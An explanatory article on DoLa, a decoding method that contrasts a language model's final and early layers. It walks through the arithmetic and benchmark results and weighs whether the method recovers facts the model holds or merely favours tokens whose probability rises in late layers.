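# Does contrasting a language model's layers bring out facts it holds, or only favour words that rise late?

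## How layer contrast chooses the next word

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a separate rule, called the decoding method, picks one. Layer contrast is a family of decoding methods that compare the model's final probabilities with those an earlier layer of the model would have produced, and prefer tokens whose probability has grown between the two.

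The best-known method of this kind is DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed it as a way to make models produce fewer falsehoods without retraining them or giving them documents to consult. They argue that it should work because models often contain facts they fail to state, and comparing layers brings those facts out. This explanation is disputed, and the disagreement is over details of the arithmetic.

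### From layers to probabilities

The models in question are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer turns each token of the text so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA-7B, the Meta model that Chuang and colleagues used for much of their analysis, has 32 layers, and LLaMA-65B has 80. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

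$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running state when it reaches layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes from it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as iterative inference, in which each layer slightly revises an existing prediction.

After the last layer comes the output step. The model rescales the final state (an operation called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a large matrix, $W_U$, that has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, its logit. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

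$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest decoding method is greedy decoding, which appends the token with the highest probability to the text and repeats. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that it is still widely used despite its simplicity. Greedy decoding uses only the final layer's probabilities, so it never picks the second-ranked token, however close that token's probability was to the top and however fast it was rising through the layers.

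To see the rise, one needs a prediction from the middle of the stack. The logit lens supplies it. Because every layer adds to the same running state, the state halfway up has the same shape as the state at the top, and it is possible to feed it to the output step early:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

This treats all the remaining layers as contributing zero. Softmax then gives every token a probability, written $q_\ell(x)$ for layer $\ell$ and token $x$. The technique goes back to a 2020 analysis of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, whose intermediate predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. But the model doesn't compute these intermediate predictions when it runs normally, and Belrose and colleagues found that the lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does.

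### DoLa step by step

Before generating any text, the user has to choose a set of candidate early layers, whose predictions the method may divide out of the final layer's prediction. Chuang and colleagues call the early layer that the method ends up using the "premature" layer. To choose the candidates, they split each model's layers into two to four contiguous blocks, kept only the even-numbered layers to save time, and picked the block that scored best on held-out questions. For LLaMA-7B the blocks were layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31, where layer 0 is the token vector before any layer has acted on it. The upper block worked better for short factual answers and the lower block for long passages, which Chuang and colleagues attribute to long passages containing many tokens that carry no fact.

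The remaining steps are automatic and repeat for every token. The method applies the logit lens to each candidate layer to get a set of probabilities $q_j$. It then picks the candidate whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's, $q_N$, as the early layer $M$ for that token.

The measure of distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$, average them to get $A = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$, then measure how far each lies from that average:

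$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{A(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{A(x)}$$

The value is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when no token has positive probability in both. Chuang and colleagues choose the early layer with the largest value because a large value means that the model changed its prediction a great deal after that layer, which in their view makes it likelier that the later layers added factual content. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found that on LLaMA-7B this rule's choices were concentrated in the shallowest layers available in the block. Their variant of DoLa changes only this step, choosing the early layer by its attention pattern, which is the set of weights it gives to the preceding tokens.

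Next comes the plausibility threshold. A token stays in the running only if the final layer gives it at least a set fraction, $\alpha$, of the probability it gives its favourite:

$$V = \{x : q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w)\}$$

Chuang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1. They took the threshold rule from contrastive decoding, an earlier method that compares a large model with a small one instead of comparing two layers of the same model. The rule prevents two kinds of error. Without it, a token that makes no sense in context could be chosen because its probability rose a hundredfold, from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. An easy token could also be wrongly passed over. If the model already gives "the" a high probability in its middle layers, that probability barely changes afterwards, so "the" scores poorly on growth. With the rule, "the" is still chosen when it has nearly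 all the probability in the final layer, because every other token falls below the threshold.

Each surviving token now gets a score, the logarithm of its growth, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathcal{F}(x) = \log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}, \qquad \hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathcal{F})$$

Tokens below the threshold get a score of minus infinity, which softmax converts to zero. The formula looks more elaborate than it is. Softmax begins by taking exponentials, and the exponential of a logarithm is the thing one started with, so the two operations cancel:

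$$\hat p(x) = \frac{q_N(x)/q_M(x)}{\sum_{w\in V} q_N(w)/q_M(w)}$$

DoLa makes a token's new probability proportional to $q_N/q_M$, the factor by which it grew between the early layer and the final one. Once both are past the threshold, a token at 0.06 can therefore outrank a token at 0.50 if it grew by a larger factor. DoLa scores tokens by the difference in log-probability alone, whereas other contrastive methods, in the general form that Wang and colleagues give, add a weighted difference to the original scores, so a high final probability still counts in its own right.

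Chuang and colleagues noticed that DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences in long outputs, so they added a standard repetition penalty. They measured decoding times only 1 to 8 per cent longer with DoLa than normal, since the model already computes the early layers' states.

### Seattle and Olympia

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is far more famous. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Washington State is", and DoLa has picked its early layer.

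| Token | Early layer | Final layer | Growth | After layer contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.16 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6.00 | 0.84 |

The final layer spreads its remaining 0.20 of probability thinly over thousands of other tokens. Greedy decoding picks Seattle. Under layer contrast, the threshold is a tenth of Seattle's 0.50, or 0.05, and only the two cities exceed it. Their growth factors add up to 7.11. Olympia's is 6, so its probability becomes 6/7.11, or about 0.84, and the model writes Olympia.

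In Chuang and colleagues' interpretation, Seattle scores well at every depth because it is the sort of word that fits the slot, while Olympia becomes more probable as the higher layers add what the model has learned about state capitals. Dividing by the early layer's probabilities removes the part of Seattle's probability that was already present in that layer.

The choice of early layer affects how strongly this happens. If a second candidate, higher in the stack, gives Seattle 0.48 and Olympia 0.25, the growth factors are 1.04 and 1.20, and Olympia wins with a probability of only 0.54. DoLa takes the first candidate because its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer is larger, about 0.083 compared with 0.004 (in natural logarithms, with all other tokens grouped together).

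Suppose the example is the same except that 0.06 of the final layer's leftover probability goes to Tacoma, another city in the state, which the early layer gave 0.005. Tacoma just clears the threshold, and its probability has grown twelvefold between the layers. After softmax, Tacoma has 0.63, Olympia 0.31 and Seattle 0.06, so the model writes Tacoma, even though its final layer gave Tacoma one-eighth the probability of Seattle. The same calculation produced Olympia in the first case, and no term in it depends on which city is the capital. Experiments are needed to show how often real models behave like each case.

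### What the two main tests measure

Chuang and colleagues tried DoLa on several tasks, including mathematical word problems and open-ended chat, but their argument rests mostly on two tests of factual accuracy. Both have a multiple-choice form in which the model writes nothing. The tester computes the probability the model gives each token of each answer offered, then combines these into a score for the whole answer. Layer contrast affects the score by changing the token probabilities. Such a test measures how a method ranks answers that somebody else has written. This is related to what the model would say unprompted, but not the same.

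TruthfulQA is aimed at popular misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot (the tempting false answer is arthritis). They wrote 437 of them by testing drafts on GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, and throwing out those it consistently got right. The target is what they call an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people so often write it. Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers, and papers on layer contrast report three scores:

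- MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best true answer gets a higher score than every false one.
- MC2 adds up the probability on all the true answers and divides it by the probability on all answers, true and false.
- MC3, as *Truth-Aware Context Selection* (2024) words it, is the average share of true answers that rank above the false ones. Other papers describe it a little differently.

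MC1, MC2 and MC3 can differ on the same question. In an invented example, a question has two true answers with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02 and two false ones with 0.03 and 0.01. The best true answer ranks first, so MC1 is 1. MC2 is 0.06 out of 0.10, or 0.6. MC3 is 0.5, because only one of the two true answers beats both false ones.

TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. In response, the TruthfulQA team released a version with one true and one false answer per question, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. They found that models did about as well on the old version and concluded that past results probably stand. Their main worry was that a model seeing all the options together could pick the odd one out. A model that scores each answer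 separately, as in the DoLa experiments, cannot do this. But a method might still gain a few points by favouring the phrasing that true answers in this set tend to have, whatever the model knows about the subject.

FACTOR tests models on ordinary prose instead of trick questions. In *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia, news reports and a set of expert answers, and cut each one off before a chosen sentence. A language model then wrote three false variants of that sentence that stay close to the original, for example by changing the year a judge took office from 1985 to 1987. The tested model gets the item right if it gives the real sentence the highest average log-probability per token. FACTOR has 2,994 items from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news and 236 from experts, and work on layer contrast mostly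 uses the Wikipedia and news items.

Muhlgay and colleagues built FACTOR's news items from articles published after the training data of the models they tested had ended. Those models cannot have memorised the articles, so part of any success on this set must come from the preceding text, background knowledge, or a sense of which sentence reads more naturally. A higher FACTOR score is evidence that a method favours true sentences over false near-copies, but weaker evidence that it brings out a particular fact the model holds.

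### What it would mean for the model to hold the fact

Chuang and colleagues report gains on both tests, and such gains have two possible explanations. On the retrieval view, layer contrast brings out facts that the model has stored but would not otherwise state. On the late-preference view, it favours whatever rises in the late layers, whether or not it is true.

The Olympia example fits both explanations. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the model already had the fact a given question asks for, which is hard to determine. Lin and colleagues remarked in 2021 that, given the state of interpretability research, it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer, in the sense that it could produce the answer under different conditions or prompts. This sense of "knows" is a reasonable starting point for a definition, but it needs tightening.

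Evidence that a model holds a fact has to be more than a nonzero probability for the answer or success under layer contrast. Softmax gives every token some probability, so by the first standard a model would hold the answer to every question whose answer it can spell. If "stored" means "layer contrast brings it out", the retrieval view is true by definition and no experiment could test it. One better check is to ask the question in many different wordings, or sample many answers to one wording, and require that the right answer appear more often than wrong answers of the same kind. Another is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal states, on other questions and test whether it ranks the right answer first on this one. If it does while the model's output is wrong, researchers call this hidden knowledge. No check should give away the answer, as a prompt that mentions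 Olympia would.

A model can also store a falsehood, as it would if it had learned only that Seattle is the capital of Washington State. The retrieval view gives no reason to expect layer contrast to help in that case. Chuang and colleagues list as a limitation that DoLa relies on the model's internal knowledge and "cannot correct misinformation acquired during training".

An independent check of whether a model holds a fact makes the question testable. One can sort the model's wrong answers by whether the check finds the right answer inside the model, then switch on layer contrast. If the retrieval view is correct, most corrections should occur where the check found the right answer. That alone would not refute the late-preference view, which is compatible with held facts sometimes rising late. Cases where a wrong token also rises late can distinguish the two views. The late-preference view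 predicts that layer contrast will promote the wrong token just as readily and make some right answers wrong.

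## The case that contrast brings out facts the model holds

Chuang and colleagues note that language models state falsehoods about things their training text described correctly, and suggest that the way models learn may be one reason. Training penalises a model very heavily for giving almost no probability to a token that does come next, so the model learns to spread its probability over everything that might plausibly follow. Some of that probability goes to sentences that contradict facts the model has also learned. On this account, a model that answers wrongly may still hold the right answer, because a phrase that merely fits the sentence may have received more probability.

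If that is correct, a decoding method could fix some errors without adding any knowledge, provided it could distinguish probability due to fluency from probability due to a fact. Chuang and colleagues propose using layer depth to do this.

### Where facts sit in the layers

Their premise is that early layers handle plausible language and later layers add facts. They say only that researchers have "loosely shown" the general pattern, citing a 2019 study by Tenney, Das and Pavlick of BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in a sentence. For the claim about facts, they rely on two 2022 conference papers.

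In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for facts in BERT's feed-forward networks, the part of each layer that works on each token's vector separately. They gave the 12-layer model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Ireland is __", and estimated how much each neuron (a single number inside the feed-forward network) contributed to the probability of the right answer. They kept only neurons that mattered across many wordings of the same fact, which was meant to exclude neurons concerned with grammar or vocabulary. About four neurons per fact remained, mostly in the topmost layers. On average, setting them to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29 per cent, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent.

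In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model that continues text as LLaMA does, on 1,000 factual statements, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original state at one token and one layer. Restoring the last token of the subject at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, and feed-forward networks contributed far more to this than attention did. Meng and colleagues also developed a way to change a fact by editing the weights of a single middle layer, for instance to place the Space Needle in Paris.

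So one team found facts near the top of BERT and the other found them in the middle of GPT-2 XL. DoLa needs facts to show up late, and the GPT-2 result could fit that requirement. Meng and colleagues describe how attention in the high layers then copies the fact from the subject to the last token. DoLa reads only the last token, because that is where the model predicts what comes next. A fact that the model looked up at layer 15 while processing "Needle" could therefore still reach the last token late. Chuang and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but it is probably the best support for their premise.

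Later work has weakened the premise by finding grammar in the same layers as facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies Dai and colleagues' method to grammar. It traces the choice of "this" or "that" to one neuron in BERT's layer 10, and the choice of "these" or "those" to another in layer 9. Dai and colleagues had located the neurons for Dublin as Ireland's capital in the same two layers. Niu and colleagues call the idea that such neurons store knowledge "at best, an oversimplification". Facts may well emerge in late layers, but if grammar does too, a late rise is not enough to identify a fact.

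A token's probability may grow in the late layers without those layers adding anything new. *PruneCD* (2025), which proposes a rival method of contrast, cites studies of model circuits in which the upper layers amplify probabilities that earlier layers have already shaped. A token whose probability grew this way would already have been the model's choice some layers earlier. Wang and colleagues nonetheless repeat the premise in their 2026 survey, citing the same two works.

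### The Soyinka map and the count of names

Neither of those works studied LLaMA, so Chuang and colleagues examined LLaMA-7B directly. They asked it who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. The answer, Wole Soyinka in 1986, was correct. For each token of that answer, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the final layer's prediction and that of every even-numbered earlier layer, then arranged the results in a grid.

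For the tokens of "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the divergence stayed very high into the upper layers, so the model was still revising its prediction close to the final layer. For function words such as "was", "the" and "in", and for phrases the model could copy from the question, such as "Nobel Prize", the divergence became very small from the middle layers on, so the model's prediction was almost final by then.

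This is the pattern we would expect if the retrieval view were right. The model had to supply the name and the year from memory, and those are the parts of the sentence that the late layers changed. But the map covers only one correct sentence. Divergence measures how much a prediction changes, not whether it moves towards the truth, so a map of a wrong answer might look the same.

To test more than one sentence, Chuang and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. At each token they recorded which earlier layer's prediction differed most from the final layer's. This was the embedding layer, layer 0, for 75.55 per cent of tokens outside names but only 35.56 per cent of tokens inside them. It was layer 20 or above for 59 per cent of name tokens and 22 per cent of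 the others.

For a quarter of the name tokens, the layer whose prediction differed most from the final one was layer 30, the last candidate and two layers from the top. At those positions, layer 30's prediction was further from the final one than the prediction read from the embedding layer, before the model has processed the sentence. Predictions for names can evidently change drastically very late, which is good evidence for the part of the premise about timing.

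Chuang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the count. They fed the model the real text of each sentence, a practice known as teacher forcing, and sorted tokens by what that text contained, which need not match what the model predicted. If the model predicted a name where the journalist had written an ordinary word, or the reverse, the token went into the wrong column. They note that labelling the model's own output by hand would be more accurate but expensive. Random errors like these would tend to make the two columns look more alike than they really are, so they probably do not explain the gap.

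A more serious difficulty is that the count sorts tokens by whether they belong to a name, which is a poor stand-in for whether the model is recalling a fact. News reports contain many names that no model could have recalled, such as those of witnesses. Ordinary tokens are also far more common than name tokens. Suppose one token in six belongs to a name. In a sample of 600 tokens, about 59 of the 100 name tokens would have their furthest layer at layer 20 or above, as would about 111 of the 500 ordinary tokens. Nearly two-thirds of the tokens with a large late change would then be ordinary ones, even though a name token is much more likely to show such a change.

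### The scores reported in 2023

Chuang and colleagues then tested whether using this late change improves answers by comparing DoLa with normal decoding on four sizes of LLaMA. The table gives percentages, with normal decoding first and DoLa second.

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | Truthful and informative | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 2.9 → 0.6 |
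| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 6.7 → 2.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 38.1 → 8.2 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 19.1 → 4.8 |

The last two columns come from the open-ended form of TruthfulQA, in which the model writes its own answer and a version of GPT-3, fine-tuned as a judge, rates whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. The best-known claim for DoLa is a gain of 12 to 17 points on this test in the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. The gain brought LLaMA-7B close to the 43.5 per cent scored by a competing method that, unlike DoLa, learns from labelled TruthfulQA answers.

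DoLa also helped MPT-7B, a model from outside the LLaMA family. Its share of truthful and informative answers rose from 26.6 to 46.0 per cent, and both its FACTOR scores went up. On their conference poster, Chuang and colleagues cited follow-up papers in which DoLa helped models that handle images as well as text, and models that other researchers had already fine-tuned for factuality. These are early results, and *Steering off Course* (2025) and other works have since retested the method on a wider range of models.

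The multiple-choice results are more uneven than the open-ended ones. LLaMA-7B gained 6.6 points on MC1, but the 13B and 65B models gained less than one point each and the 33B model's score fell. Chuang and colleagues attributed this to MC1 being a winner-takes-all score that fluctuates easily, and MC2 and MC3 did rise at every size. Every model improved on FACTOR, by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

The open-ended gain depends partly on how often a model answers, because the judge treats "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative. LLaMA-33B gave that reply to 38.1 per cent of the questions with normal decoding and to only 8.2 per cent with DoLa. Its combined score rose by 17 points, the largest gain of the four, while the share of its answers rated truthful fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. Among the questions it tried to answer, about 51 per cent of its answers were truthful and informative before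 and 53 per cent after. For LLaMA-7B, which seldom declined to answer, that share rose from 28 to 41 per cent, which makes the smallest model the best evidence for retrieval here. The 33B result offers some support too, since the model attempted half as many questions again without becoming less accurate, and the questions it used to decline may have been harder. Still, most of its gain came from answering more often.

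Chuang and colleagues also found improvements of 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA, whose questions need several facts in sequence, and of roughly 2 points on school-level mathematics problems for every LLaMA size except 7B. In a chatbot test, GPT-4 compared long answers and often preferred those written with DoLa, but this is weak evidence of factual accuracy. Asked how many atoms are in a grain of salt, LLaMA-33B with DoLa answered $7.025 \times 10^{25}$, nearly 200,000 times too many even for the grain weight it gave. GPT-4 scored the answer 8 out of 10 and called the result reasonable.

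### Whether a gain has to be recall

The example that best supports the retrieval view is a TruthfulQA question about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed. With normal decoding, LLaMA-33B answered July 4, 1776, the day Congress adopted the text and the day Americans celebrate. With DoLa, it answered August 2, 1776, when most of the delegates signed.

That date must have come from the model's weights. DoLa doesn't change the weights or consult documents, and the only thing it takes from the test data is the choice of one block of layers from two to four candidates. That choice carries at most two bits of information, far too little to encode the answers to hundreds of questions. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers*, use similar reasoning for SLED, a later Google Research method, which they describe as aligning a model's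 output with its "intrinsic knowledge".

"August" must have cleared the plausibility threshold, so it was a serious option for the model before any contrast. A rule that boosted whichever month happened to rise late might produce August by luck, but it would be much less likely to get the day, the 2nd, right as well. Recall is the most natural explanation for this answer. However, Chuang and colleagues picked this example, and beside it they print a case in which DoLa replaced "I have no comment" with a false claim about red shoes.

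The reasoning becomes weaker when it moves from one date to an average score. Contrasting layers adds no facts to the model, but it does add a new rule for choosing among answers, and a rule can raise a score because it suits the test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions written, like TruthfulQA's, to catch models out with popular falsehoods, and it ranks the true answer first on 26 of them and second on 35. Always taking the second choice would score 35 instead of 26, because the model's first choice is usually wrong on this test. On everyday questions, where the first choice is usually right, the same rule would do far worse than taking the first choice.

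Layer contrast lowers the ranking of tokens that were already probable in the early layer, and these may well include popular misconceptions. The reordering can also help for reasons unrelated to the subject of the question, for instance if it happens to favour the wording of TruthfulQA's true answers.

Defenders of the retrieval view can fairly say that ranking the truth second on 35 questions out of 100 is a kind of knowledge. But this shows only that the model's probabilities carry some information about the truth, which nobody doubts, and not that the model had the answer to a particular question and failed to state it. FACTOR is better evidence for the retrieval view because its false sentences are altered copies of true ones and popular myths play little part in them, though the gains there are smaller. LLaMA-7B's open-ended answers are better evidence still, because the model had to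 write them without options to rank.

Chuang and colleagues conjecture that DoLa failed on a small GPT-2 model because the model had learned too few facts. They also accept that DoLa cannot correct misinformation learned in training. This makes TruthfulQA an awkward test for DoLa, since a model has probably learned the benchmark's popular falsehoods in training. For DoLa to bring out the truth on such a question, the model must have learned the correction as well as the myth, and kept the two distinct enough for its layers to treat them differently. That is plausible for the date the Declaration was signed, which many histories give correctly, but less so for a myth that few writers have corrected.

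## The case that contrast only rewards words that rise late

The late-preference view has no single author. It is based mainly on arithmetic that follows from DoLa's formula, and the rest comes from separate studies of what the upper layers do.

### When contrast replaces the top token

Suppose the final layer gives token $a$ the highest probability, so greedy decoding would write it, and $b$ is a less probable token that clears the plausibility threshold. DoLa ranks tokens by growth, so it puts $b$ above $a$ when

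$$\frac{q_N(b)}{q_M(b)} > \frac{q_N(a)}{q_M(a)}$$

Moving each layer's probabilities to their own side gives

$$\frac{q_M(a)}{q_M(b)} > \frac{q_N(a)}{q_N(b)}$$

The left side is how many times as probable $a$ was as $b$ at the early layer, and the right side is the same ratio at the final layer. So $b$ overtakes $a$ whenever this ratio shrank between the two layers, even though $a$ is still more probable at the end. If several tokens overtake $a$, the one for which the ratio shrank by the largest factor ranks first. In the Olympia example, Seattle was 9 times as probable as Olympia at the early layer but only 1.67 times as probable at the final one. The threshold keeps the right side at 10 or below, so any surviving token that was less than a tenth as probable as $a$ at the early layer is certain to overtake it.

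This condition does not depend on whether a word is correct. If the prompt were "The largest city in Washington State is", the right answer would be Seattle, but if the layers gave the same numbers as before, contrast would replace it with Olympia. A real model would probably give different numbers for the new prompt, but the rule does not guarantee that.

A defender of the retrieval view can reply that greedy decoding does not measure truth either. It uses the final probability as a rough guide, and contrast may use a better one. That is fair, so the arithmetic shows only that contrast can replace right answers with wrong ones, not how often it does. But we have more reason to trust the final probability at the outset, because training pushes it towards the patterns of real text. Training puts no such pressure on the ratio between the final layer and a logit-lens reading of a middle layer,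 so we need experiments to find out whether that ratio is a useful guide.

The condition also penalises a model for reaching the right answer early. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.60 at the early layer and 0.70 at the final one, while a wrong token rises from 0.05 to 0.08 and no other token clears the threshold. The right token's probability grew by a factor of 1.17 and the wrong one's by 1.6, so contrast gives the wrong token a probability of 0.58.

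Very small early probabilities make the rule more erratic. If Tacoma's early probability in the earlier example were 0.002 instead of 0.005, its final probability of 0.06 would still clear the threshold, but its growth factor would be 30, compared with 6 for Olympia and 1.11 for Seattle. A change of 0.003 in a prediction that the model does not normally use would therefore raise a wrong answer's probability after contrast from 0.63 to 30/37.11, or about 0.81. The plausibility threshold does not prevent this because it applies only to the final layer's probabilities.

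At the other extreme, an early layer that gives every token the same probability $c$ has no effect on the ranking. Each surviving token's score is $\log q_N(x) - \log c$, so every score shifts by the same constant and DoLa chooses the same token as greedy decoding. *PruneCD* measured early-layer predictions that were close to flat.

Even a nearly flat early distribution can change the ranking, though. Suppose the early layer gives $a$ a probability of one in 50,000 and $b$ one in 200,000. The two would look identical on a chart of probabilities, but $a$ is four times as likely as $b$. If $a$ is only three times as likely in the final layer, the contrast ranks $b$ above it.

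DoLa's way of choosing the early layer makes this situation more likely. It picks the layer whose distribution over the whole vocabulary has the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the final layer's. That divergence is close to its maximum when the final layer concentrates on a few tokens and the early layer spreads its probability over thousands, so DoLa tends to select layers at which all the serious candidates have tiny probabilities. The ratios among those probabilities then decide the outcome, although they hardly affect the divergence.

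### Tokens that rise whatever the sentence says

If a token's probability rises in the late layers in almost every context, its rise in a particular sentence is weak evidence about that sentence. The logit lens produces this pattern for some tokens.

Belrose and colleagues measured the lens's bias by comparing its average prediction over a large sample of text with the final layer's average prediction. If the lens were unbiased, each token would have the same average probability in both. In the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, the gap was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers, even with a version of the lens that also runs the model's last layer. For comparison, the gap between the final outputs of a small model and a much larger one from the same family was 0.0068 bits.

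A gap of 4 to 5 bits means that the final layer gives the tokens it favours 16 to 32 times the probability the lens gives them, on a geometric average weighted by final-layer probability. Olympia won the two-city example with a growth factor of only 6.

Belrose and colleagues point out that someone who knew the direction of the lens's bias could make money by betting on the tokens it under-weights. Contrast divides by the lens's probability, which amounts to placing that bet at every step. If the lens always gives a token an eighth of the probability it should, contrast gives that token an eightfold advantage over one the lens treats correctly, whatever the sentence is about.

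Belrose and colleagues studied how to read a model's intermediate states, so the consequence for decoding is an inference from their result. The bias changes the ranking only when it differs among the few tokens that clear the threshold. It may also be smaller in LLaMA than in GPT-Neo, a family for which the logit lens is known to work badly. Belrose and colleagues' method, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer and has much less bias. Running DoLa with the tuned lens would show how much of DoLa's gain depends on the flaws of the logit lens.

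An experiment in the DoLa paper's appendix gives another reason to doubt that contrast works as the Seattle example suggests. Chuang and colleagues tried using only layer 0 as the early layer. In LLaMA, the layer-0 prediction depends on the last token alone. After "is", it gives the same probabilities whether the sentence concerns Washington State or frogs. It therefore cannot contain a plausible wrong answer to the question for contrast to divide out. (In MPT-7B, layer 0 is even less useful. That model uses the same weights to read tokens in and to score them at the output, so its layer-0 prediction is close to a copy of the last token, and Chuang and colleagues excluded it.)

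The table gives LLaMA's MC3 scores on TruthfulQA, in per cent.

| Model | Normal decoding | Contrast with layer 0 only | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 19.2 | 30.1 | 32.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20.8 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 24.2 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 22.7 | 31.2 | 34.3 |

Taken at face value, these scores mean that contrasting with a layer that has not processed the question gives between 67 and 84 per cent of DoLa's gain. This is compatible with the retrieval view, since layer 0 holds no answer to the question and growth from there to the top layer includes every fact the model recalls. But that growth also includes everything else the model works out from the sentence, such as its grammar and topic. The part of the gain that depends on dividing out an early, fluent, wrong answer is at most the difference between the last two columns.

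### Late layers that adjust frequency and confidence

The upper layers also do work unrelated to any particular fact. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found, in the last layer of several models, two kinds of neurons that change how confident the model is.

Stolfo and colleagues found a kind of neuron, which they call a token frequency neuron, that raises or lowers each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often that token occurs in the training text. They found these neurons in Pythia 410M, a small research model whose training text is public, and in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to move towards the token frequencies in its training text, and these neurons control how far they move.

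Greater activity in one neuron in the last layer of Pythia 410M makes the model less confident and brings its output closer to plain word frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues did not expect the neuron to do this by lowering common tokens and raising rare ones. This happens because the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. So a rare token can rise in the last layer because the model is becoming less sure of its answer, and layer contrast cannot distinguish this rise from the rise of a recalled fact.

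Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, propose a simpler mechanism behind such neurons. They looked for a single vector that, when passed through the output step, produces approximately the word frequencies of the training text. They found one in every family of models they examined, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia. Any final state is then the sum of some amount of this vector, written $\lambda$, and a remainder that depends on the context. After softmax, the probability of a token $w$ becomes

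$$p(w) \propto f(w)^{\lambda}\, L(w)$$

where $f(w)$ is approximately the token's frequency and $L(w)$ comes from the remainder. When $\lambda$ is 1, word frequency counts in full; at 0 it plays no part; below 0, common words lose out.

Liu and colleagues found that $\lambda$ falls as a passage of Wikipedia text goes on and the model has more context. When they shuffled the words, $\lambda$ stayed high, and when they switched to a different article halfway through, it jumped and then fell again. It also tended to be lower in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B it fell below zero in long passages, so that model suppresses common words without help from a decoding method.

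The same formula shows what layer contrast does to frequency. The logit lens uses the same output matrix as the final layer, so a prediction read from an early layer splits in the same way, with its own $\lambda_M$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{q_N(w)}{q_M(w)} \propto f(w)^{\lambda_N - \lambda_M}\,\frac{L_N(w)}{L_M(w)}$$

If the early layer mostly predicts common words, $\lambda_M$ is larger than $\lambda_N$ and the exponent is negative, so contrast penalises common tokens in every sentence. Suppose Seattle occurs 25 times as often as Tacoma in the training text, and $\lambda$ falls from 0.6 at the early layer to 0.1 at the final one. The frequency term alone multiplies Tacoma's growth by $25^{0.5}$, or 5, relative to Seattle's. It would also help Olympia, another city less famous than Seattle, whatever the prompt.

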